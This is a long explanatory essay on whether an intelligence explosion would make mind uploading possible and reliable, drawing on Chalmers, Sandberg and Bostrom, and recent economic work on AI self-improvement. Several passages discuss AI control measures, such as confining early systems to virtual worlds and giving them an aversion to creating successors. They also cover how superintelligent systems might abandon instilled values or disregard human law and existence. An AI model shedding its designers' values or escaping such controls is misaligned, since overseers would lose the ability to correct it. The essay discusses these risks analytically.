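# Mind uploading after an intelligence explosion, and what would make it reliable

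## What uploading and an intelligence explosion are

Mind uploading means moving a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Nobody has done it or built a working model of a whole human brain, so the subject is still mostly philosophy, with some neuroscience. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to intelligence far above the human level, which would happen if each generation of machines designed a more capable one. Either could happen without the other, since people might learn to upload minds without superhuman machines, and such machines might never upload anyone. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the fullest account of how an explosion could lead to uploading and what a person considering it would want to know first.

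His paper drew a large and divided response. Uziel Awret edited two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on it, and opened the first with *Introduction* (2012). In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers judged that about four of the 26 articles wholeheartedly endorsed the idea of an explosion, another eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were flatly sceptical. Roughly twelve dealt mainly with whether the explosion, or human-level AI, would happen at all. Only three dealt mainly with consciousness and three with personal identity, although whether uploading would be worth having depends on those topics.

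### The intelligence explosion

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers leaves out this condition when he quotes the passage. Good also thought that designers would need to understand more about the human brain, or human thought, before they could build such a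 machine, and he expected it to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

Chalmers replaces "ultraintelligent" with a three-level scale. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The explosion itself is the step from AI+ to AI++, and his formal argument for it depends on the premise that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. For this argument he measures intelligence only by behaviour and dispositions to behave, so a system could count as AI++ without having any experiences.

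People often confuse an intelligence explosion with a speed explosion. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and that at some point the designers are programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes one year, then six months, then three months. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, so in theory speed becomes infinite within four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made an argument of this kind in 1985. Physics would stop the process somewhere, but Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits. The two kinds of explosion are logically independent, since machines could get faster without getting cleverer, or the reverse. People have used the word "singularity", which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in 1983, for both kinds and for much else.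 Chalmers uses it only for the intelligence explosion that Good described, whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it.

### Emulating a brain

Most proposals for uploading depend on whole-brain emulation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the standard technical survey, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), after a workshop of specialists in 2007. *Whole Brain Emulation* describes the basic idea as scanning one particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original.

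They borrow the word "emulation" from computing, where a program can imitate an old machine closely enough to run the old machine's software. A simulation need only match the outward results, whereas an emulation also has to match the internal workings that produce them. They make this exact in a footnote. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. One rule, f, carries each state to the next, and another, g, turns states into output:

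x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system, with its own states X and rules F and G, simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original if, in addition, F is the same rule as f once each state of one system is matched with a state of the other. An impersonator who gave all of someone's answers for an afternoon through quite different mental processes would at best be simulating that person. The distinction matters later because the main argument that an upload would be conscious relies on its inner organisation as well as its behaviour.

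Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding. A brain very probably contains chaotic processes, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs no longer resemble each other, so even an excellent model would drift away from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise, which would make the model's behaviour practically indistinguishable from something the original might have done. Chalmers gives much the same answer to the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky, who had objected that an exact copy of a human being might require repeating the history of the universe from the beginning. The model only has to approximate the essential components and their relations to within ordinary fluctuations, and it will then do the sort of thing the person might have done.

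The builders also don't need a theory of how brains produce thought. In principle they need only an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part responds to its neighbours, and the large-scale behaviour should follow. Sandberg and Bostrom don't claim that this could be done without any understanding of the brain. Someone has to know which data are relevant, and enough about normal brain activity to recognise when a model has gone wrong.

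### How uploading might proceed

Chalmers expects that a destructive method may come first, and he describes one called serial sectioning. Technicians freeze a brain and record, layer by layer, where the neurons and other relevant components are and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model that includes an accurate simulation of how neurons behave, and run it. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation, and interpretation involves more than Chalmers's short description suggests. Software has to correct the images for distortion, noise and missing data, trace each cell from slice to slice, find the synapses (the junctions between neurons), identify each cell's type and estimate the settings that govern its activity. The model also needs a simulated body, and possibly a simulated world for the body to live in.

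A frozen brain need not be scanned immediately. Cryonics companies already preserve brains at low temperature shortly after death, hoping that later technology will revive or scan them. Chalmers points out that nobody knows whether the preserved tissue retains enough information for this. If it does, one brain could be uploaded several times as scanning improves, and might even be revived itself in the end.

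Gradual uploading moves a brain's processing to a computer piece by piece, so there is no single moment when the brain stops and the computer starts. In nanotransfer, the most discussed version, tiny devices enter a living brain and each attaches to a single neuron. The device learns to reproduce the neuron's behaviour and maps its connections to other cells. When the imitation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron, perhaps leaving the cell's receptors in place and sending the processing to an outside computer by radio. It then moves to another neuron and repeats the process, until none of the original neurons is left. The work might take hours or years, and the person could be awake throughout.

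Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, two of the contributors to the symposium, pictured this process ending in a dramatic moment when the computer assembles the data and the copy comes into being. Chalmers replies that there is no such moment, because a complete working system exists at every stage. The system is wholly biological at first, then 99 per cent biological and 1 per cent silicon, and so on until it is all silicon. On his view, if the person changes location at all, they do so gradually, as each neuron is replaced.

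A non-destructive method would leave the original brain intact. Nanotransfer devices might in principle do this, if they recorded the neurons without replacing them. Better still would be a scanner that works from outside the skull, like functional magnetic resonance imaging (which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow), but fine enough to record the activity of individual neurons and synapses. In 2010 Chalmers saw no such technology on the horizon, and *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014), a lightly revised excerpt from the 2010 paper, keeps that judgement. If a non-destructive method succeeded, the original person and an upload who remembered entering the scanner could both claim to be the same person.

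Reconstructive uploading doesn't require the brain. The builder works from whatever records survive, such as old brain scans and medical files, genetic material, sound and video recordings, the person's writings, and the testimony of people who knew them. Chalmers suggests that because all human brains share a great deal of structure, a superintelligence might be able to use these limited records to narrow the possibilities far more than one would expect. Of all the uploading methods, this one depends most on an intelligence explosion, because no human team would know how to begin.

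### Why an explosion raises the question

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for human beings if AI+ or AI++ systems exist: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Isolation means that people have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because either the people or the machines live in a virtual world. Inferiority means that people and machines share a world and interact, with people as the lesser party. Integration means that people become superintelligent themselves.

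He argues for integration largely by elimination. Extinction is plainly bad from a self-interested point of view. He likens isolation to a cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. Inferiority may not be workable, since the artificial systems would almost certainly run far faster than people do, and he fears that it would greatly diminish the significance of human lives. He concedes that inferiority looks more attractive if the machines value human happiness above everything else, but he would still much rather be their peer.

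Integration could begin without uploading, since drugs, genetic changes, surgery or implants might all make a brain more capable. Chalmers doubts that these methods can go far enough, because biological processing has speed limits and the brain's architecture may also limit what it can think. He writes that people who want to match nonbiological systems in the long run will "probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". They would do this by uploading, hopefully while remaining themselves. A faithful upload would have the same abilities as the original person, perhaps at higher speed, so someone would still have to enhance it.

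This reasoning applies only to people who want to keep up, not to those content with a slower life among well-disposed beings more capable than themselves, and different people could choose different options. Uploading could also come first, with enhanced uploads becoming the first AI+ and leading to the intelligence explosion.

### Five questions, and what "reliable" means

The question of whether uploading would work can mean five things. The first is whether anyone could build a computer system that functions as a given person's brain does. The second is whether anyone would. Superintelligent machines might be able to do it but have no interest in doing so, and Chalmers wonders whether our successors would care to reconstruct every person who ever left a record. The third is whether the upload would be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be it, as there is something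 it is like to taste coffee. The fourth is whether it would be the same person. The fifth is whether anyone could know that it was conscious or the same person. A faithful upload will insist that it is both, whether or not this is true, and no instrument can detect consciousness directly.

Sandberg and Bostrom made several of these distinctions in their list of success criteria. An individual brain emulation produces activity more like that of the original brain than that of any other. An emulation that fits a social role can do a human job or, at the limit, fool the person's friends. A mind emulation has subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have produced. A personal identity emulation is a continuation of the original person. They say it is not obvious how these achievements relate or whether success at the brain level guarantees the rest, and they leave the criteria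 beyond individual brain emulation largely unexamined.

The question about sameness needs care because "the same" has two meanings. Philosophers call two things qualitatively identical if they are alike in every quality, as two new coins from one mint may be. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, as the child in an old photograph is the same person as the adult looking at it, however little they now resemble each other. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has exactly the same kinds of conscious state. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers still dies, and the twin's survival is at most some consolation. So even if an upload were conscious and a perfect likeness of the original person, it would remain an open question whether that person was still alive.

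Uploading is reliable if it regularly produces a conscious continuation of the person and people have good grounds to believe that it does. The word "continuation" allows for the view, held by some philosophers, that a person could survive in the way that matters without strict numerical identity. The definition doesn't depend on whether anyone would use the method. It requires good grounds because people have to decide whether to be uploaded. A procedure might preserve everyone who went through it, but if nobody had a sound reason to think so, a patient about to let a surgeon slice up their brain could not rely on it.

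## The argument that an intelligence explosion would make uploading possible

Nobody knows how to record a human brain in enough detail to upload its owner, or how to turn such a record into a working model, but a superintelligence might. Chalmers's formal argument stops at superintelligence. He doesn't argue that uploading technology would follow, and only expresses the hope, in a passage about frozen brains, that after an explosion "extraordinary technology might be possible here". But he framed the argument to cover abilities other than intelligence, and one can extend it to the ability to emulate a particular person's brain.

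### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The basic argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers calls the three premises equivalence, extension and amplification. If all three are true, there will be AI++ before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevented an explosion counted as a defeater.

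Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will be able to emulate before long, and an emulation would behave roughly as a person does and so count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on almost no planets, anyone who wonders about it will be living on one where it did. In his reply, Chalmers accepted that worries like this raise doubts, and relied mainly on the argument from emulation.

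That choice creates a problem for the argument that an intelligence explosion would make uploading possible. If people can emulate brains within centuries by their own efforts, they don't need an explosion to do it. If they can't, the argument from emulation fails, and the equivalence premise needs other support. The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because emulating some human brain might be easier than faithfully emulating a particular person's. Still, the case for uploading is stronger if human-level AI comes from something other than brain science.

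Machine learning now looks more promising. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Prediction markets and models based on computing power now give central estimates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and people checked. The report defines artificial general intelligence as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also notes that such forecasts have a poor basis for calibration, but Chalmers's argument only requires human-level AI "within centuries".

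The extension premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says biological reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because anyone who builds a human-level system that way can then improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. An opponent of this premise would have to hold that humans are at or near a limit, either of intelligence itself or of what they can create.

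Chalmers supports the amplification premise with Good's series of machines, each of which designs a better one. The series depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Whether the thesis is true depends partly on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers grants that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version, such as its logarithm. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements about who or what is more intelligent, and on which a large enough multiple of the human score would plainly be superintelligence.

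### The version without "intelligence"

Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing, or that anyone could compare a person's with a machine's. Chalmers therefore gives a second version of the argument, which uses only specific capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, and programming ability might be one. H is some other capacity that people care about, such as skill at a certain kind of reasoning. G(a) is the amount of G that system a has.

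G *strictly tracks* H in a class of systems if, whenever G(a) is greater than G(b),

H(a)/H(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

So a system with twice as much G as another has at least twice as much H. G *loosely tracks* H if, for every level y of H, there is some level x of G such that any system with more than x of G has more than y of H. Loose tracking allows a huge rise in G to produce only a small rise in H, as long as enough G will raise H above any given level.

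Let G′(a) be the highest level of G in any system that a can create. G is self-amplifying, starting from human beings, if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ across the sequence of increasingly capable systems that follows. Suppose people create AI₁, whose G is δ times theirs, with δ > 1. By strict tracking, the best system that AI₁ can create has at least δ times the G of the best system that people can create. So AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own G, and after n generations G has risen by a factor of at least δⁿ. G therefore eventually exceeds any given level, and if G loosely tracks H, H does too.

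If G rises by 10 per cent each generation, δ is 1.1, and a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, because 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If the amount of H that people want requires a thousandfold rise in G, it takes 73 generations, only 24 more. This is why Chalmers doesn't need G and H to correlate closely.

He relaxes the assumptions further. The tracking needs to hold only within one type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as the job requires. G can also track H′, the capacity to create systems that have H, instead of H itself. For example, a brilliant but miserable designer of minds might still be good at designing happy ones.

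### Brain emulation as H

Now let H be the ability to emulate a given human brain. This use of the argument goes beyond anything in Chalmers, and it needs one repair. Loose tracking requires H to rise without limit, but emulation has a natural stopping point. Once a model's errors are smaller than the brain's own random noise, more accuracy gains nothing. So the argument needs only one sufficient level of G:

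1. G is self-amplifying, starting from human beings.
2. There is some level of G at which a system could emulate a given brain, or could build a system that does.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be systems able to emulate a given brain.

This argument is less demanding in one way than talk of an explosion suggests. G only has to reach the finite level required for uploading, and it can stop rising after that.

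The second premise is the weak point. If the brain is a machine, it must be possible in principle to understand it well enough, but it doesn't follow that being good at designing AI would lead to that understanding. Understanding a brain also takes measurements, which intelligence alone doesn't supply. The argument concerns brains that someone can still examine, and no amount of G would recover a brain if no information about it survived. Even with a living brain, the pace of laboratory work may matter more than the intelligence of whoever directs it.

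### Limits and diminishing returns

Chalmers sorts what could go wrong into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. A structural obstacle would mean that no interesting capacity amplifies itself. Human intelligence might be near the upper limit, or higher levels might exist but people can't build anything that reaches them. He finds both unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had only recently come close to a ceiling, and because people already seem able to improve on systems they can program.

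He takes diminishing returns more seriously. Suppose that a 10 per cent gain in one generation leads to 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. After three generations the total rise is 18 per cent. After infinitely many it is still only about 21 per cent, because

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

In this series, each machine is better than its designer, but there is no explosion. So Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his observation that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one.

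In the symposium, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers answers that his argument stipulates a minimum increase at every step, which rules out such a series. That is correct, but it leaves open whether real systems would keep achieving the minimum. McDermott doubts that too, because no method of improvement can be extended without limit. Chalmers replies that he needs extendible methods only to get from AI to AI+, where a small extension is enough. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to think of new methods rather than exhaust the old one. He also argues that small differences between designers can make large differences to what they design. As an example, he says that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and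 designing nothing of importance.

The Turing example isn't strong evidence. Turing worked with other people's mathematics, and inventing a computer once doesn't show that the next gain would be as large. An audience member at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody that shows how much the proportionality thesis assumes. Teachers can teach other teachers, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone believes this. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually bring diminishing returns. An AI designer can change the hardware and the architecture, which a teacher can't do to a pupil, but whether that prevents diminishing returns is an empirical question. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his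 commentators concentrated on it.

Even a stalled explosion might be enough for uploading if the machines were fast. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years, though it might be no cleverer than they were. If human scientists could solve brain emulation with a few thousand years of thought, a 21 per cent gain in intelligence and a very large gain in speed could be enough to solve the parts of it that require only thought.

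The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord raised a different kind of limit, based on the theory of computation. Ordinary computers belong to a class of systems that can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Bringsjord argues that no system in this class could create one in a more powerful class, so ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. He adds that humans belong to the more powerful class, which would put even human-level AI out of reach. Chalmers replies that mice, apes and Einstein may all fall within the ordinary class, which leaves plenty of room in it for something far more intelligent than Einstein. A machine could also use noncomputable processes in nature, if there are any, by manipulating the physical world. Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are in the higher class. If they are, engineers should also be able to use whatever natural processes put them there.

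The last reply defends the possibility of AI but weakens the case for uploading. If human thought depends on noncomputable processes, an ordinary computer can't emulate a brain, however good the program, and an upload would need hardware that exploits the same processes. Chalmers says elsewhere that a computational duplicate of a brain is possible only if the brain's parts work in computable ways. Neither he nor Bringsjord settles here whether they do, but most of the discussion of uploading assumes that a computer would be enough.

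### Evidence that AI research amplifies itself

In 2010 the proportionality thesis rested on intuition. AI systems now do a good deal of work on AI, and economists have begun to estimate how much this speeds up further AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when the process would produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems make AI progress faster and faster without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.

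Their condition for accelerating progress comes from a feedback loop. Better AI adds to research effort, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make better AI. Progress accelerates if the product of the strengths of these three links is greater than 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on many benchmarks. They set the link from research effort to algorithmic efficiency at 1, because both have roughly tripled every year. They set the link from efficiency to capability at about 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. The product is then greater than 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

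They had almost no direct evidence for the remaining link, so they made a rough estimate. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey for a system card said that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the 15 per cent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

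The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, since people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them and faster engineering doesn't speed up every part of research. It may also be too low for the present, because the gain per point has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, the company's Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025. Two of the economists, in a note published by the evaluation group METR (2026), call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Much of this evidence comes from companies describing their own products. Sarma and colleagues call AI's effect on AI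 research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and want the companies to measure it in a standard way.

Missing the threshold would matter less for uploading than for a true explosion. Let E be the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when the existing level of technology, A, rises by 1 per cent, with all the feedback loops counted. Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10 per cent a year, so that dA/dt = 0.1 × Aᴱ. If E is 1.5, A rises a hundredfold in 18 years and would go to infinity in 20. If E is 1, the borderline case, the hundredfold rise takes 46 years. This matches Chalmers's steady 10 per cent a generation if every generation takes the same time. If E is 0.5, the rise takes 180 years. In the halving series, A never rises a hundredfold, because its total growth levels off at about 21 per cent. Growth that falls short of an explosion in the economists'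 sense could still make uploading possible within the centuries that Chalmers allows.

This reassurance depends on E staying constant. Cunningham and colleagues think it could well fall, because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. If training a model takes two equally expensive processes and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves, and the other process then limits further progress. They expect growth spurts of this kind. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, E has been well below 1, which is evidence against the proportionality thesis as a general truth about technology. The hope is that AI will be different because it adds a feedback loop that farming didn't have.

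How long each generation takes also matters. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth towards infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that it requires the time per generation to shrink rapidly towards zero. A finite target can be reached at a steady pace. Chalmers's 49 generations would take 49 years at a year each, or about four years at a month each.

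### From designing AI to emulating brains

None of these measurements concerns brains. A correlation obstacle exists if G amplifies itself without also increasing H, the capacity we want. Chalmers regards whether this happens as an open question for most capacities. He guesses that an explosion is more likely to increase the capacity to do science than the capacity to be happy. Brain emulation is science, so it ranks fairly high in his rough ordering.

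Cunningham and colleagues give a reason for more caution. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research, so those could accelerate while the broad ones lag behind. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all capabilities, and they expect the fastest progress in fields such as mathematics and software, where a machine can easily check its answers. An AI trying to write a faster training program can run the program and time it, but one trying to emulate a person's memory has to find out what the brain tissue does, and has no comparable test that it can repeat quickly.

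Chalmers could fall back on H′ and say that a great designer of AI needn't understand brains if it can design a system that does. This reply helps less with emulation than with happiness, because the specialist system would still need a source of information about how brains work, and its designer would have to know which of many candidate systems had got it right. However, Cunningham and colleagues allow that narrow progress could spill over into other areas. A system working only to raise a benchmark score might discover a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would be very useful in a science with scarce data.

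Uploading also needs physical machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip design, and chip production, where AI and robots build more chips. Only the software loop does not improve hardware. It could yield a better program for modelling neurons, perhaps one that needs less computing power, but scanning a brain requires physical instruments. The second premise of the argument would therefore be much harder to defend if the explosion were confined to software than if it also extended to factories and laboratory instruments.

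### Why anyone would upload people

A system able to upload people might still not do it. Chalmers calls this kind of failure a manifestation obstacle, and he thinks it is the most serious of his three kinds of obstacle to the explosion itself. Manifestation obstacles include situational defeaters, such as disasters and shortages. He notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources such as energy, though he expects enough energy for many generations of AI+. Politics can also cause shortages. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

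Motivational defeaters, which Chalmers considers the most likely kind, are unwillingness and active prevention. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might block AI+ because of its dangers, they agreed that it would not, since a foreign power might then get there first. Such rivalry could lead governments and companies to pursue superintelligence. It gives them much less reason to upload the public, because doing so gives a country no obvious advantage over its rivals. The motives for increasing G may therefore not lead anyone to use H.

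Whether uploading is offered then depends largely on who decides how the advanced systems are used. If the systems are tools that answer questions and carry out instructions, their owners decide, and they might offer uploading for the same reasons people offer medical treatment, whether for money, out of compassion, or because they want it themselves. Chalmers doubts that this would last, because he thinks someone will eventually create systems with goals of their own, if only by emulating a brain and enhancing it.

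Whether those systems would upload people depends on what they value. Chalmers writes that if a system values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, we can't expect humans to survive in the long run, let alone to receive a service that takes so many resources. Valuing conscious life in general might not be enough either, because a superintelligence that wanted there to be many happy minds could probably create new ones with fewer resources than it would need to reconstruct existing people neuron by neuron. It would have to care that particular people continue. It would also have to believe that an upload continues the original person, or at least defer to that person's view, since a benevolent system that considered uploading a form of death would otherwise refuse to do it. Finally, it would have to care about consent, or it might upload people who had chosen to stay as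 they were.

People might try to build these values in. If a system values fulfilling human wishes, its designers must make sure it doesn't do so by changing the wishes. If it instead shares human values directly, it might compete with people for what both want. Either way, the values have to last through every generation of systems up to the one that can do the uploading, and a system might drop them if an emergency required a powerful successor immediately. Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right and rationality comes with intelligence, a superintelligence might be benevolent without this work. Chalmers leans towards Hume's view that a system can have any goals, however intelligent it is.

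The economist Robin Hanson trusts law more than shared values, and suggests that people could deal with advanced machines through contracts, much as an older generation makes arrangements with a younger one. Under such contracts, people could pay to be uploaded. Chalmers answers that they may have too little to offer, and that the machines may see no reason to respect human law. He finds the history of contact between indigenous and invading societies discouraging.

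Some safety measures would hinder uploading. Chalmers suggests giving early AI systems a strong aversion to creating further intelligent systems, which would slow an explosion down. But an upload is an intelligent system, and an enhanced upload could be a very capable one, so an AI with that aversion would have a reason to refuse to create uploads. He also suggests keeping early systems in a virtual world and telling them as little as possible about human beings. A system under those restrictions couldn't emulate a brain, because it would need about the most detailed information on a human being that there could be. This raises the question of whether anyone should trust a superintelligence to upload them.

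### If uploads come first

If brain emulation came first, it would be the route to AI. Chalmers points out that emulation is not an extendible method. Once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent, so reaching AI+ requires something else.

Emulations could still help with that step. They could run on faster hardware or work together in large numbers. Researchers could also alter them or use them to learn how thinking works. A team of emulated engineers running at a hundred times human speed would do a century's thinking in a year, even if none of them became cleverer. The team might find an extendible method and start an intelligence explosion.

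Chalmers would prefer this order if people could bring it about. He calls emulations and enhanced human beings *human-based AI*, and his first maxim is to build AI of this kind first. An emulation would probably keep the basic values of the person it came from. Those values are imperfect, but in ways people have long experience with. If uploads came to dominate the world, they would also have a better reason than most machines would to offer uploading to everyone else, since they would have been through it themselves and some of their friends would still be biological.

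He doesn't claim that emulations would be safe. A desire for self-preservation that is harmless in humans might lead emulations to favor other emulations over humans, and emulations would differ more from humans if someone made many copies of one person or adjusted their values after starting them up. He refers readers interested in the legal and political problems to Hanson, who wrote in 1994 about a world in which uploads come first.

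Chalmers thought in 2010 that other kinds of AI might well arrive before brain emulation, and that trying to delay them was probably unrealistic. The systems that now help with AI research come from machine learning, not from brain emulation. If one of them leads to superintelligence, whether it would want to upload anyone depends on values that its makers have to instil, since it won't have inherited them from a person. If brain emulation comes first, human scientists will have to produce the first upload, perhaps with help from AI no more capable than they are.

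## The limits that greater intelligence might not remove

An intelligence explosion confined to reasoning or programming might not supply the microscopes, laboratory animals and time that brain emulation needs. Chalmers's correlation obstacle allows for this in general terms, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) explains in more detail where extra intelligence stops helping. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to build probes for studying small groups of neurons, is very hopeful about what AI will do for biology.

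### What thinking has to wait for

Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs in millions of copies. He uses the same definition in a later essay on AI's risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks five things would still limit such an AI: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the unpredictability of complex systems, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

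The speed of research is limited because cells grow and animals learn at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished. Researchers can watch most of a zebrafish's brain at work only in the first week or two of its life, before pigment blocks the view. A study of what a mouse remembers after a year takes a year, even if a more intelligent researcher designs it.

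If a research programme needs R years of thinking and L years of laboratory work, machines that think s times as fast as people would cut the total from R + L to R/s + L. With 70 years of thinking and 30 of laboratory work, even infinitely fast thought would leave 30 years, making the programme only about 3.3 times as fast. Building more laboratories would reduce L, but not below the time needed for the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before.

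Greater intelligence can't always make up for missing data. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where ingenious people have proposed many theories but lack the measurements to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to uploading. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. The diary contains far too little information to work out the state of the writer's brain. This is a serious difficulty for reconstructive uploading, because if two different people could have left the same records, even a superintelligence couldn't tell from those records which of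 them did.

Human constraints matter too. A destructive scan kills a living subject, so somebody would have to decide whether to allow it.

Amodei guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology, including neuroscience, into five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because experiments and new instruments need a certain number of attempts. He devotes one sentence to uploading, which he thinks is "almost certainly possible in principle" but probably outside the five-to-ten-year window because of technical and social difficulties.

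Amodei doesn't say what the difficulties are, so the sentence is weak evidence by itself. If they are purely technical, he must think that unaided human scientists would need more than 50 to 100 years to achieve uploading. At ten times their pace, 200 years of work takes 20. He is therefore forecasting a delay, which fits easily within the centuries that Chalmers allows. His forecast also assumes AI that is not very far above the best human scientists. He expects such AI to help build still better AI, but he thinks diminishing returns would make this matter less than people imagine. Anyone who expects AI++ soon afterwards will disagree with him about that.

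### The case for fast progress anyway

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, take the bottleneck argument seriously and still think it more likely than not that a century of technological progress would follow within a decade of AI matching human researchers. To allow for laboratories, they adapt a formula that economists use for the production of ideas. A is the level of technology, C is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and P is the physical input, such as equipment and hands-on labour:

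growth rate of A = α × (C^0.7 × P^0.3)^0.75 × A^−2.4.

Here α is a constant. The last term makes progress harder as the easy discoveries run out, and the exponent 0.75 reflects the waste when many researchers duplicate each other's work. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If P stays fixed, C has to rise about 80-fold to make progress ten times as fast, because 80^(0.7 × 0.75) is about 10. If thinking were the only input, a 22-fold rise would be enough. The difference is small compared with the growth they project for AI research effort, which is ten-million-fold over the decade even in their conservative scenario.

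This formula assumes that thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, but according to the bottleneck argument it can't. If mapping a brain takes a certain number of hours on a microscope, and every microscope is busy, more thinking helps only if it leads to a better microscope. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a more conservative formula, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times faster, before accounting for easy discoveries running out, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear".

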